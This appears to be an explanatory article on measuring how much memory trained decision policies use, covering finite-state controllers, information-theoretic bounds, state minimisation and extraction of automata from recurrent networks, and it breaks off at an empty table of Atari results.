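# Measuring how much memory a trained decision policy uses

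## Policies, histories and memory states

In the study of automated decision-making, a policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot arm, a program that plays video games or a cart in a simulated warehouse, picks its next action. At each step, the agent receives an observation and then acts. Engineers often train policies instead of writing them, usually as neural networks. Training produces a large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how much the policy relies on what happened earlier. Measuring a policy's memory means quantifying that reliance. Researchers have proposed several measures, some in states of a machine and some in bits, and these can differ greatly for the same policy.

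A policy needs no memory when each observation shows everything relevant to the decision, because a table from observations to actions is enough. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) starts from this case. A fully observable problem always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. This guarantee fails when two situations produce the same observation but require different actions. The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each action changes a hidden state that the observations only partly reveal. The best next action in a POMDP can depend on the entire history of actions and observations.

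The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, ending with the current observation. A policy gives the probability of each action for every history. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With only two possible observations and two possible actions, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, by the tenth step. A policy could in principle treat each one differently, but most useful policies group nearly all of them together. Policies that use only the latest observation are called reactive or memoryless.

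A memory state is one of the distinct internal conditions a policy can be in before it receives its next observation. A policy with finitely many of them is a finite-state controller, and *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) defines it by four things:

1. a finite set of memory states;
2. the state in which the controller starts;
3. a rule that gives the probability of each action, from the memory state and the current observation;
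4. a rule that gives the probability of each next memory state, from the old one, the observation and the action.

With a single memory state only the observation can make a difference, so the controller is memoryless.

Meuleau and colleagues count states differently. Their controller first updates its state with the new observation, then chooses an action from the state alone, which makes it what automata theory calls a Moore machine. A memoryless policy then needs as many states as there are observations, whereas it needs only one under the four-part definition. Two papers can therefore report different state counts for the same behaviour.

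Under either convention, a finite-state controller can remember events from long ago. A controller with two states can hold one fact for a million steps if its update rule leaves the state unchanged, whereas a policy that keeps only the last four observations loses every event after a few steps. Meuleau and colleagues note that a finite-state controller can remember only a finite number of events, but that these can lie arbitrarily far in the past.

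A carrier is whatever takes the information from one step to the next. In a recurrent neural network, the carrier is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at each step from the previous list and the new observation. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, studied game-playing networks whose carrier is a stored context of the last four screen frames, which the network takes as input together. Carriers can also lie outside the network, for instance in a file or in the agent's position. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, warn that a robot policy can encode a cue in the robot's pose, and they run separate tests to detect this.

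### A cart that needs one bit

Peshkin and Shelton's *Learning from Scarce Experience* describes roughly the simplest task in which memory helps. A cart moves left or right along a line of positions, one step at a time. It picks up a load at the left end and earns one unit of reward each time it drops a load at the right end. The cart can sense its position but not whether it is loaded. Each trial starts at the left end and lasts 100 steps.

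At the two ends, position settles the action. In between it doesn't, because a loaded cart should go right and an empty one left, and a memoryless policy has to use the same probabilities for both. One bit repairs this. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, explain how for an earlier version of the task: set the bit at one end, keep going while it stays set, clear it at the other end, and come back while it stays clear. (Their bit sits outside the policy, which reads it as part of the observation. The logic is the same.)

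Peshkin and Shelton trained controllers with different numbers of memory states and averaged the results over 80 runs. The memoryless controllers learned fastest but settled at a much lower return. Controllers with two or more states could all reach the optimal return of 13, but states beyond the second only slowed learning. On a line of five positions, a length that Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling also used, the first delivery takes four moves and each later one takes eight, so the 13 deliveries fall on moves 4, 12, 20 and so on up to 100.

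Extra memory states can make a good policy easier to find, even when the policy doesn't need them. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) searched for good controllers in McCallum's maze, a small test problem in which different places give the same observation. The best policy has a value of 7.63 with one memory state and 11.27 with two or more. Yet local search, which improves a controller by small changes, found an optimal policy in 34% of runs with two states, 57% with three and 63% with four. Lusena and colleagues describe this effect as consistent across all three of their search methods, but their figures for the genetic algorithm in this maze (36%, 30% and 32%) don't show it. An engineer may still have good reason to give a controller more states than its final behaviour needs, in which case the controller's size is a poor guide to how much memory that behaviour needs.

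### Counting in bits

Unlike state counts, measures in bits depend on occupancy, which is how often each history occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. Changing the policy or the environment can therefore change the number of bits.

The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty in an outcome *X*:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses, four with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with 1/64 each. The entropy is 2 bits, compared with 3 bits for eight equally likely winners, which is the maximum for eight outcomes. Someone reporting the winners of many such races therefore needs an average of only two binary digits per race, using a one-digit codeword for the favourite and a six-digit codeword for each of the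 four outsiders.

A controller that must remember a left-or-right cue and act on it later needs two memory states, regardless of how often it occupies each one. The cue's entropy does depend on these frequencies. It is 1 bit if the cue points left or right with equal probability, and 0.47 bits if it points left nine times in ten.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Y* is known. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average amount by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. In *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, Witten (2018) gives the example of a noisy telephone line on which Alice sends the letter *X* and Bob hears the letter *Y*, so I(X;Y) is what Bob learns per letter. Witten also proves that a listener who receives a second signal besides *Y* learns at least as much about *X* as from *Y* alone. Extending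 a record of the past therefore never reduces its information about an action.

What memory research mostly uses is conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

This is how much information *Y* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*. Dann and colleagues take *X* to be the action, *Y* the past and *Z* the current observation. If the result is zero at every step, the action depends only on the current observation. Suppose the cart has five positions and follows the optimal policy, and we pick a step at random from a long run. At either end, the position alone determines the action, so the past adds nothing. At the three positions in between, the past adds one bit, which is whether the cart moves left or right. The cart makes six of every eight moves from those three positions, so the average is 0.75 bits.

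The quantity is never negative, and it never exceeds the smaller of the uncertainties that remain in *X* and in *Y* once *Z* is known (*The Information Complexity of Decision Trees*, 2026). The cart has two moves to choose from, so a past of any length can contribute at most one bit to a single choice.

Bédard proves the data-processing inequality in a few lines: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Processing *Y* therefore cannot add information about *X*. Suppose a memory records a fair left-or-right cue and gets it wrong one time in ten. The memory contains 0.53 bits of information about the cue, and an action that depends only on that memory can contain no more, whatever rule produces it. Real policies also use the current observation, but the inequality still applies because it also holds for conditional mutual information, as *Threshold Rates of Codes Ensembles*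 (2022) notes.

For a policy with *K* memory states, write *M* for the memory state before the current observation *O* arrives, and *A* for the action. If the action depends on the past only through *M* and *O*, then

I(A; past | O) ≤ H(M | O) ≤ log₂ K

An action can't carry more bits about the history than the memory does, and the memory can't hold more bits than the logarithm of its number of states. But the memory can be full even when the action shows no trace of the past. The bound on the action also fails if part of the history reaches it through a carrier that nobody measured, so Li and colleagues require the measured memory to be the only carrier before they report any bits.

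### The two-cue corridor

A slightly larger task, the two-cue corridor, shows what happens when a policy has to hold information for a while before using it. The cart can't show this because it uses its one bit on most of its moves. At the first step in the corridor, the agent receives a first cue (left or right), a second cue (left or right) and the colour of the wall (red or green), and then it starts walking. The three are independent, and each has two equally likely values.

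| Step | Observation | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cues and the wall colour | forward |
| 2–4 | blank | forward |
| 5 | junction one | turn as the first cue indicated |
| 6–8 | blank | forward |
| 9 | junction two | turn as the second cue indicated |

The blank steps all look the same. The two junctions look different, so the agent doesn't need to count its steps. The passage looks the same after a left turn as after a right turn. No later observation repeats a cue. The colour never affects any action; it represents the many things an agent observes but has no use for. A policy that performs the task without error produces eight different histories by step 2, one for each combination of cues and colour, and each has a frequency of one in eight in the policy's occupancy.

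The design follows a robot-manipulation task from Li and colleagues, without a wall colour. An early cue shows which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in. The robot waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

### Four meanings of "how much memory"

Suppose someone has trained a recurrent network until it walks the corridor perfectly, and asks how much memory it uses. The question might be about behaviour: how many memory states does any policy need in order to act like this one? The answer doesn't depend on how the network works inside, and two networks that give the same action probabilities for every history get the same number. (A machine extracted from the network's hidden state also has a number of states, though not necessarily this number.)

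Memory use can also be measured as the number of bits that pass from the past into the actions. This quantity is a conditional mutual information, and it can differ from step to step because a cue affects some actions but not others.

An engineer who inspects the network's internals may instead want to know how many bits it stores. The hidden state could keep the wall colour until junction two, since the task does not prevent this. Those bits would then be in memory, but an observer who saw only the agent's turns could not detect them.

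Finally, the storage ceiling is the number of bits the carrier could hold, however the policy uses it. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction for their robot policies, separating the rate the behaviour requires, the rate of the code the network has learned, the capacity of its set of codes, and the footprint in bytes. These figures can differ enormously. The game-playing networks in *Memory Lens* receive four frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels, three of them from the past. At eight bits per pixel, the three past frames give a ceiling of 169,344 bits, while a choice among sixteen actions can carry at most four bits of information.

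## The smallest memory that reproduces a policy's behaviour

An observer can work out how much memory a policy must have by watching it act, without looking inside it. For example, a policy that always turns correctly at junction two of the corridor must have kept the second cue somewhere. Dann and colleagues quantify this memory as the policy's behavioural memory capacity, which is the smallest number of memory states with which any controller could act exactly as the policy does.

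Their definition covers episodes of a fixed number of steps. It assumes a memory with *K* possible states and an update rule. The rule takes the step number, the latest observation, action and reward, and the old memory state, and it returns the new memory state. *K* states are enough if some update rule makes the following true at every step:

P(action | current observation, memory state) = P(action | current observation, entire past)

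The capacity C(π) of a policy π is the smallest *K* for which such a rule exists.

Anyone who knows the behaviour exactly can in principle find C(π) by trying every update rule with one state, then every rule with two, and so on, because there are finitely many rules of each size. In practice there are too many to try, but this search isn't necessary. The corridor, for example, has eleven possible observations, three actions and nine steps, which allows about 10⁷¹⁵ update rules with four states, even without the reward as an input.

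### When two histories can share a state

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, concerns machines that read a string one symbol at a time. Applied to policies, its idea is that two histories can share a memory state if the policy gives the same action probabilities after both whenever they are extended by the same observations and actions.

Two histories that some continuation separates can't share a memory state, because from a shared state that continuation would lead to the same later state and so to the same action probabilities. A controller also needs only one state per class of inseparable histories. The post *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* gives the construction for deterministic policies. Each class becomes a memory state, and when an observation *o* arrives, the controller moves from the class of history *h* to the class of *h* followed by *o*.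 Any member of the class can serve as *h*, because two histories that agree after all continuations also agree after those that begin with *o*.

One example in the post is an agent that reads a stream of zeros and ones and outputs 1 as long as it has never seen two ones in a row. It needs three states, however long the stream is: no pair yet and the last digit wasn't a one, no pair yet and the last digit was a one, and a pair has occurred. If the next digit is a one, the agent still outputs 1 from the first state but not from the second. If the next digit is a zero, it outputs 1 from either of those states but not from the third.

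Some simple rules have infinitely many classes. Suppose the agent outputs 1 whenever the number of ones so far is a perfect square. Five more ones bring a count of four to nine, which is a square, but bring a count of nine to fourteen, which isn't, so the agent must be in different states after four ones and after nine. A similar argument applies to any two squares, so no finite number of states is enough.

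### Partition refinement in the corridor

Partition refinement finds the classes by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them. For example, a corridor controller that remembers everything has eight possible memories between any two steps, one for each combination of cues and wall colour. At each of these points, the method starts with all eight in one group and splits the group if its members respond differently to the next observation. This separates the memories by first cue just before junction one and by second cue just before junction two. Everywhere else the agent walks forward whatever it remembers, so the eight stay together.

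The next step is to split any group whose members lead to different groups one step later, and to repeat this until nothing changes. Each round extends a distinction one step further back. The distinction between first cues reaches the start of the walk in three rounds. The distinction between second cues reaches the point just before junction one in the fourth round, where it splits two groups into four, and reaches the start in the seventh. An eighth round changes nothing. The procedure never separates red from green, because no action depends on the colour.

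| Memory held just before | What it must distinguish | Memory states |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | nothing | 1 |
| steps 2 to 5 | both cues | 4 |
| steps 6 to 9 | the second cue | 2 |
| the end, after junction two | nothing | 1 |

A controller can reuse its states at different steps, so it needs only as many as the most demanding step requires. The corridor policy's capacity is therefore four. Li and colleagues also arrive at four for the robot task that the corridor is based on, although the robot chooses between only two options at each decision.

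This count would fall to two only if some combinations of cues never occurred, for example if the two cues always agreed. Making some combinations rare wouldn't lower it.

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) proves a similar theorem for agents with limited memory, but it groups histories by what the environment will do next, not by the policy's future actions. Two observation histories are in the same class if every controller with at most *m* memory states would face the same distribution of later observations after either one. Merging the histories in each class gives the smallest model of the environment that reproduces what all those controllers would observe, and Nixon proves that this model is unique. In the corridor, all eight histories merge right after the first step, because the blank passages and junctions come in the same order whatever the cues were.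 A simulator of the corridor can discard the cues immediately, but a policy moving through it needs four states, so a low count of Nixon's classes is no evidence that a policy needs little memory.

### How the convention changes the count

A policy that sees a red, yellow or green lamp and presses the button of the same colour needs only one memory state if its action rule can read the lamp, as in the definition by Dann and colleagues. It needs three states, one for each button, if it is written as a Moore machine, whose action depends only on its memory state.

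Any controller whose action rule depends on the observation has an equivalent Moore machine. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* describes how to build it by splitting each state into one copy for every action it can produce. This multiplies the number of states by at most the number of actions. For the corridor, the number doubles to eight. Four Moore states output the forward action, one for each pair of cues, and four more are used at junction one, where the agent must turn left or right and remember the second cue. The agent can reuse these eight states for the rest of the walk.

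A memoryless policy needs at most one Moore state per observation, and it can need fewer. A policy that responds to each of a hundred observations with either "left" or "right" needs only two states.

The number of states needed also depends on whether the controller has a clock. Dann and colleagues let both the update rule and the action probabilities depend on the step number, so a policy that sounds a horn on every tenth step has a capacity of one. A controller that must apply the same rules at every step needs ten states to count the steps. Nixon explicitly separates the two cases. His one-state controller can listen at the first step and open a door at the second if it has a clock, but would need another state without one. The corridor needs four states either way, because its junctions look different.

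Randomness inside the controller matters even more. For example, a two-state controller might move left with probability 0.7 in one state and 0.3 in the other, and switch state with probability 0.1 after every move. For an observer who doesn't know the state, the probability of a left move starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.564 after one left move, 0.602 after two and 0.621 after three, and keeps rising with each further left move. A controller with deterministic updates has to reproduce all of these probabilities, so it needs more and more states as the episode gets longer, while the original needs only two. Dann and colleagues allow only deterministic updates, so they would assign this policy a large capacity.

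### Counting relative to an environment

The corridor policy needed only four states because only certain histories occur in the corridor. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) includes this dependence on the environment in its definition of when a learning agent has stopped changing. The definition uses the smallest number of Moore states that can produce the agent's future behaviour in a given environment, over all futures that have a non-zero probability there. This number can only fall or stay the same over time, so it always reaches a limit, and the agent's behaviour has converged once the number stops falling.

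Abel and colleagues also give upper bounds. If an agent behaves like a memoryless policy, its limiting size is at most |O|, the number of possible observations. If it behaves like a policy that reads the last *k* observations, the limit is at most |O|ᵏ. When a controller's action rule reads the current observation directly, the controller needs to store only the other *k* − 1, so its bound is |O|ᵏ⁻¹. These bounds are often far too loose to be informative. For the Atari networks in *Memory Lens*, which read four frames, |O|⁴ is 2 to the power of 225,792.

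The definition tests each history separately for whether some agent with *n* states could take over from there, and the replacement can differ between histories. Once the corridor agent has seen its cues, its replacement can therefore have them built in. The corridor policy's size falls from eight before the first step, the same as the Moore machine above, to three (forward, left and right) after the cues, although it hasn't made either turn yet. An agent that tries two levers, settles on the better one and pulls it forever has a limiting size of one, although it has to remember which lever it chose. Abel and colleagues therefore measure how much an agent's future behaviour will still vary with what it observes. The count by Dann and colleagues is better suited to measuring what the agent carries from its past.

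### Transitions that never occur

When we count only histories that actually occur, there can be more than one smallest controller, as happens in the corridor when the controller has no clock. Between the junctions, the policy must remember whether the second cue was left or right. These two memories can share states with the four it needed while waiting for junction one, because the agent never meets junction two before junction one and never meets junction one twice. Each of the two can use any of the four existing states, as long as they use different ones, so there are twelve possible arrangements. Each gives a four-state controller that walks the corridor perfectly. The controllers differ only in how they would react to histories that never occur, such as meeting junction two too early or junction one a second time.

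So the minimal machine is no longer unique, and finding one is harder. Two memories are compatible if they never require different actions after any continuation that can follow both. "Second cue left" and "second cue right" are each compatible with the waiting memory "left, left", but not with each other. Compatibility therefore doesn't sort memories into separate classes the way Myhill–Nerode equivalence does, and merging all memories linked by a chain of compatible pairs would produce a controller that turns the wrong way.

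The same problem arises in circuit design, where a specification often leaves the output open for inputs that will never arrive. Paull and Unger studied such incompletely specified machines in 1959. When every transition is specified, the classical minimisation algorithm is fast, taking time proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* states. For incompletely specified machines, *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* (Pfleeger, 1973) examined two ways of reducing the number of states, filling in the open entries and splitting states. Pfleeger showed that with either one, deciding whether *k* states are enough is NP-complete. No known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

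Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, solve the problem exactly for many practical cases. In a Mealy machine, the output depends on the state and the current input, as in a controller whose action rule reads the observation. Their program looks for groups of compatible states such that every original state belongs to at least one group and, for each input, all the successors of a group lie together in some group. It writes these conditions as a logical formula for *n* groups, passes the formula to a solver, and raises *n* until the solver finds a solution. In their worked example, seven states shrink to three, and more than one grouping works. The program chooses the starting value of *n* by first looking for a set of states that are all incompatible with one another, since each of these needs its own group. The corridor's four waiting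 memories are such a set, so a clockless controller needs at least four memories.

The same difficulty arises for someone who has only recordings of a policy, because the policy's behaviour outside those recordings is unspecified. *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) describes Gold's version of the problem, which is to decide whether any machine with at most a given number of states agrees with a finite list of input strings, each paired with the last output that followed. Gold proved that this is hard by translating a satisfiability problem from logic into it.

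A trained network produces some action even for impossible histories, but training never shaped those responses. A network that has just passed junction one might react to a second junction one in a way that depends on the wall colour or on how many blank steps it has seen. Resolving the ambiguity by counting over all conceivable histories would include these untrained differences, and the count could be much larger than four or even infinite.

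### What a task demands and what a policy uses

Capacity is a property of a policy, and a task requires only the lowest capacity among the policies that solve it, so a particular solution may use more. Suppose the corridor had a tenth step at which any action was acceptable. A policy that went left there if the wall had been red and right if it had been green would need eight states while waiting, four after junction one and two after junction two, although the task would still require only four, two and one.

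The memory a task requires is also harder to calculate when more than one action is acceptable in a state. Renkin and colleagues point out that three states can be compatible in pairs without all three being compatible together. If the acceptable actions are left or forward in one state, left or right in another, and forward or right in a third, any two states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. This problem doesn't arise for a fixed policy, because its action probabilities are already set.

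Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) prove in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that a task with a short description can require a very large memory. In their setting, an agent always sees which state it is in but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The environments have the same states but differ in where actions lead. The agent needs one policy that reaches a target with probability 1 in all of them. For every *n*, there is a problem with 2*n* environments and about 4*n* states in which every successful policy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states.

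In the problem behind the theorem, the environments come in *n* pairs, and the agent first passes *n* forks where it cannot choose the branch. At each fork, one environment of the corresponding pair always sends the agent one way, its partner always sends it the other way, and all the other environments send it either way with equal probability. Each fork therefore rules out exactly one environment, leaving *n* possible after the last fork. The agent then gets *n* guesses at the true environment. A correct guess takes it to the target, and a wrong one only moves it on to the next guess.

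To be certain of success, the agent must name every environment that is still possible, and it has exactly enough guesses to do so. The forks can leave 2ⁿ different sets of possible environments. If two of these sets led to the same memory state, the agent would have to cover more than *n* environments with *n* guesses, and it would sometimes fail. With ten forks, there are 20 environments and about 40 states, and the agent needs 1,024 memory states. With twenty forks, it needs more than a million. These amount to only ten and twenty bits, because the agent only has to remember which way each fork went.

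For trained networks, the more common problem is that a policy uses far more states than its task requires because of trivial differences in its action probabilities. The definition requires these probabilities to be exactly equal, but many networks compute them from continuous scores, which almost never agree to the last decimal place after two different histories. If a corridor network turns left with probability 0.950 after a red wall and 0.951 after a green one, it counts as using the colour, and its capacity rises as much as if its whole strategy depended on colour. The Atari networks of Dann and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they take the action with the highest score, except for a random choice in 5% of steps. Small differences in score then usually leave the action probabilities unchanged.

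An observer without access to the network can't settle such cases either. Distinguishing 0.950 from 0.951 takes nearly 400,000 visits to each of the two histories, even if a gap of two standard errors counts as proof. Dann and colleagues conclude that estimating C(π) from samples is infeasible for anything beyond toy problems. They measure a conditional mutual information instead. It never exceeds log₂ C(π), and such small differences hardly affect it.

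## Extracting a finite-state machine from a recurrent policy

Finding a policy's smallest memory from behaviour alone requires its exact action probabilities after every history, which nobody has for a large network. Someone with access to the network can also read its hidden state at every step. Hidden states may never repeat exactly, so counting distinct ones reveals little about how much memory the policy uses. A network in the corridor could store the cues "left, right" as slightly different lists of numbers at steps 2 and 3, and act identically from both. Extraction methods group such hidden states, treat each group as one state of a finite machine, and work out how the machine moves between states.

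If the extracted machine acts exactly as the network does, the network's behaviour needs no more states than the machine has, and minimising the machine gives the smallest number that would work. In practice, the machine and the network usually act differently on some histories. The count then describes only the machine, and the network's behaviour may need more or fewer states.

### Dividing the hidden state into boxes

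Early methods dealt with networks that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it, much like a policy with two actions. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks of this kind on binary strings. They noticed that the hidden states of a trained network form clusters and hypothesised that these clusters correspond to the states of a finite-state machine.

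The method divides the output range of each hidden unit into *q* equal intervals. With *N* units, this divides the space of hidden states into *q*ᴺ boxes. The search starts in the box that contains the network's initial hidden state and feeds the network each possible symbol in turn. If the new hidden state falls in an unvisited box, that box becomes a new state of the machine and the search continues from there. If the box is already a state, the search only records the transition. The first hidden state to reach a box represents the whole box from then on. The search stops when it finds no new boxes, and a standard minimisation algorithm then merges equivalent states.

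In their worked example, a network with two units has learned to reject strings with three zeros in a row. Dividing each unit's range into three intervals gives nine boxes, and the search visits six of them. The minimised machine has four states and accepts exactly the right strings. Its states record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, or has already contained three in a row.

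Different values of *q* can give different machines for the same network. Omlin and Giles tried every value from 2 to 10, discarded the machines that misclassified any training string, and kept the smallest one left. They tested this rule on 25 networks with eight hidden units each, trained on 1,000 strings that a random 10-state machine had labelled. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, and the chosen machines 0.02%.

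That result is very good for recovering the rule behind the training data, but awkward for measuring memory. The network is wrong 4.59% of the time, so a machine that is almost always right must disagree with it. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer. This instability is part of how the network behaves, but the ten-state machine leaves it out.

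Larger networks also have far too many boxes. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on networks with 50 or more hidden units, using only two intervals per unit. Even the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ boxes. The search was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. They could process almost none of the strings of length 1,000, because the others eventually led to transitions that the search hadn't reached.

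Alternatively, one can record many hidden states and cluster them into *k* groups. This requires choosing *k* beforehand, and if *k* is too small, the algorithm merges hidden states that lead to different behaviour. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, warn that the shortcuts needed to make clustering computationally feasible can produce a machine that misdescribes the network even on its training set. They instead infer the machine from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

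### Learning a machine from queries

Weiss and colleagues also rely mainly on inputs and outputs, but they choose the inputs as they go. They use L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a machine from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks a complete candidate machine against the network and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

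Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings that have no two 1s in a row. L\* begins by testing the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so the first candidate has one state and accepts everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "11". L\* then also tests each string with a "1" added to the end. The network accepts "1" but rejects "11", so the empty string and "1" need different states. "11" needs a third state because the network rejects it even before another "1" is added. Adding any symbol to one of these three strings produces a string that matches one of the three on both tests, so the next candidate has three states, and it is correct.

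L\* turns the Myhill–Nerode idea into a procedure. It gives two histories different states once it finds a continuation after which the network behaves differently. Every pair of states in a candidate machine therefore reflects an observed difference in the network's behaviour. If the candidate has *n* states, any machine that reproduces the network's behaviour over all possible strings needs at least *n*. Boxes and clusters do not guarantee this, because they can separate hidden states that lead to the same behaviour.

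The equivalence query is the hard part, because no one can check a network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, cruder machine, built by partitioning the hidden states. At first, all hidden states belong to a single region. The program explores the candidate and the crude machine side by side, and stops in two cases:

- **The network classifies a string differently from the candidate.** The string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to improve the candidate.
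- **One region corresponds to two different states of the candidate.** The program takes a continuation that the candidate treats differently from these two states, and runs it on the network after each of the strings that led there. If the network disagrees with the candidate, L\* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

The first split creates many regions, and each later split adds one more. The program accepts the candidate when the two machines agree, but their agreement doesn't prove that either matches the network. In one experiment, the program accepted a two-state machine that turned out to match the network poorly.

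The method works very well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units per layer on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of rules for strings of zeros and ones. The smallest machine for each grammar has at most five states, and the method recovered each correct machine in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks, some with as many as 500 hidden units, on languages defined by random machines, and recovered the exact target language in 36 cases. The number of hidden units made little difference to the size of the extracted machine. For ten-state targets, all three networks with 500 units gave ten-state machines, whereas one of the three with 50 units gave a machine with 155 states.

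When a network has learned a more complicated rule, the number of states extracted can depend on when the experimenter stops. One pair of networks learned to recognise balanced parentheses, a rule that no finite machine can follow to unlimited depth. L\* added one level of nesting to its machine with each new counterexample, up to a depth of eight. The program then found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had classified all its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on both its training and test sets but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

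Another problem with applying L\* to a policy is that it could overstate the memory the policy needs. L\* can query the network with any sequence of symbols, which makes sense for a network that classifies strings, but many sequences of observations, such as meeting junction one twice in the corridor, never occur in a policy's environment. L\* would add states to reproduce the network's untrained responses to these sequences.

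### Quantised bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) developed a method for policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. The method uses only situations that arise when the policy runs. They make the network's own memory discrete and then extract the machine from it, rather than building a separate machine to imitate the network.

The networks first turn each observation into a short list of features. They update the hidden state from these features, and choose the action from the updated hidden state alone, as in a Moore machine. Koul and colleagues proceed in six steps:

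1. Run the trained policy in its environment and record the observation, the features and the hidden state at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a small middle layer and then reconstructs the input from it. Here each unit in the middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy network, so that features and hidden states have to pass through the discrete middle layers.
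4. If the modified network performs worse, train it further to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run the modified network, give every distinct code in the hidden-state autoencoder its own machine state, do the same for observations, and tabulate the transitions that occur.
6. Minimise the machine, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

The middle units need a different activation function, φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x). It is flat around zero, so a unit can settle on 0 more easily than with an ordinary tanh. Rounding to three values blocks the usual calculation of gradients, so during training the method passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged.

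In the fourth step, Koul and colleagues train the network to match the original's whole distribution over actions, which they found much more stable than training it to choose the same actions. They also tried to train networks with discrete memory from scratch but could not get good performance on Atari games, so they start from an ordinary recurrent network and convert it.

The fifth step usually produces too many states. A middle layer with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ (about 3.4 × 10³⁰) possible codes. Only a tiny fraction occur, but several of those can stand for the same memory. In the corridor, the network might use different codes for "left, right" at steps 2, 3 and 4. Minimisation removes these duplicates if the codes lead to the same actions under every continuation in the table.

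The table contains only observed transitions, so most of its entries may be blank. Koul and colleagues therefore use Paull and Unger's method for incompletely specified machines. Because of the blanks, the method can merge states that no recorded continuation distinguishes, so the final number of states depends on which runs were recorded.

### Tests against known machines

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest machine. In Mode Counter, the environment moves between four hidden modes, and the agent has one action for each mode. It earns a reward at the end of the episode if it has chosen the right action at every step. In one version, Amnesia, the current observation is enough to identify the mode. In the second, Blind, the observations are useless, so the agent has to count steps through a fixed sequence of modes. In the third, Tracker, the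 agent needs both the observations and a count of steps.

The policies had eight recurrent units. For each version, Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of sizes for the two autoencoders, and in all but one case they recovered the smallest machine. The machines shrank from 6 or 7 states to 4 for Amnesia, from 12 or 13 to 10 for Blind, and from as many as 91 to 10 for Tracker.

The four states in Amnesia are one Moore state per action. The table shows that each observation leads to the same state, whatever state the machine was in before, so having four states doesn't mean that the policy remembers anything.

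The exception was Tracker with four units in each autoencoder. This machine acted correctly 98% of the time and had 50 states after minimisation instead of ten. Inserting either autoencoder alone gave perfect performance, so the combined errors of the two caused the problem.

The Tomita grammars gave a similar result. Grammar 5 accepts a string if it contains an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. With 16 units in the middle layer, the extracted machine had 316 states before minimisation and the correct four afterwards. With eight units it started with only 192 states, but 115 remained after minimisation, and its accuracy was 96%. (Koul and colleagues name grammar 6 as the only one for which they missed the smallest machine, but their table shows this case as well.)

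Small errors can have a large effect because minimisation merges states only if they agree after every possible sequence of further inputs. Suppose many codes stand for "even zeros, even ones", and one of them has a wrong transition. That code now needs its own state. Any code that can lead to the faulty one may also need its own state, because the same inputs from a correct code end in a different result. A network that follows a very simple rule can therefore yield an approximate machine with many states.

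Grammar 6 accepts a string if the difference between its numbers of ones and zeros is a multiple of three. Recognizing these strings takes only three states, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The network was only 99% accurate on this grammar, so some of the extra states may reflect what it had learned. A state count alone can't separate the network's errors from errors introduced by the autoencoder.

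### Atari policies

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games, for which nobody knew the smallest machine. Each policy saw one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale image at a time and had 32 recurrent units. To make the recorded hidden states more varied, they ran the trained policy for a random number of steps and then let it act at random 30% of the time. They extracted four machines per game, using different autoencoder sizes, and the ranges below cover all four.

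| Game | Network's score | Minimised machine's score | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
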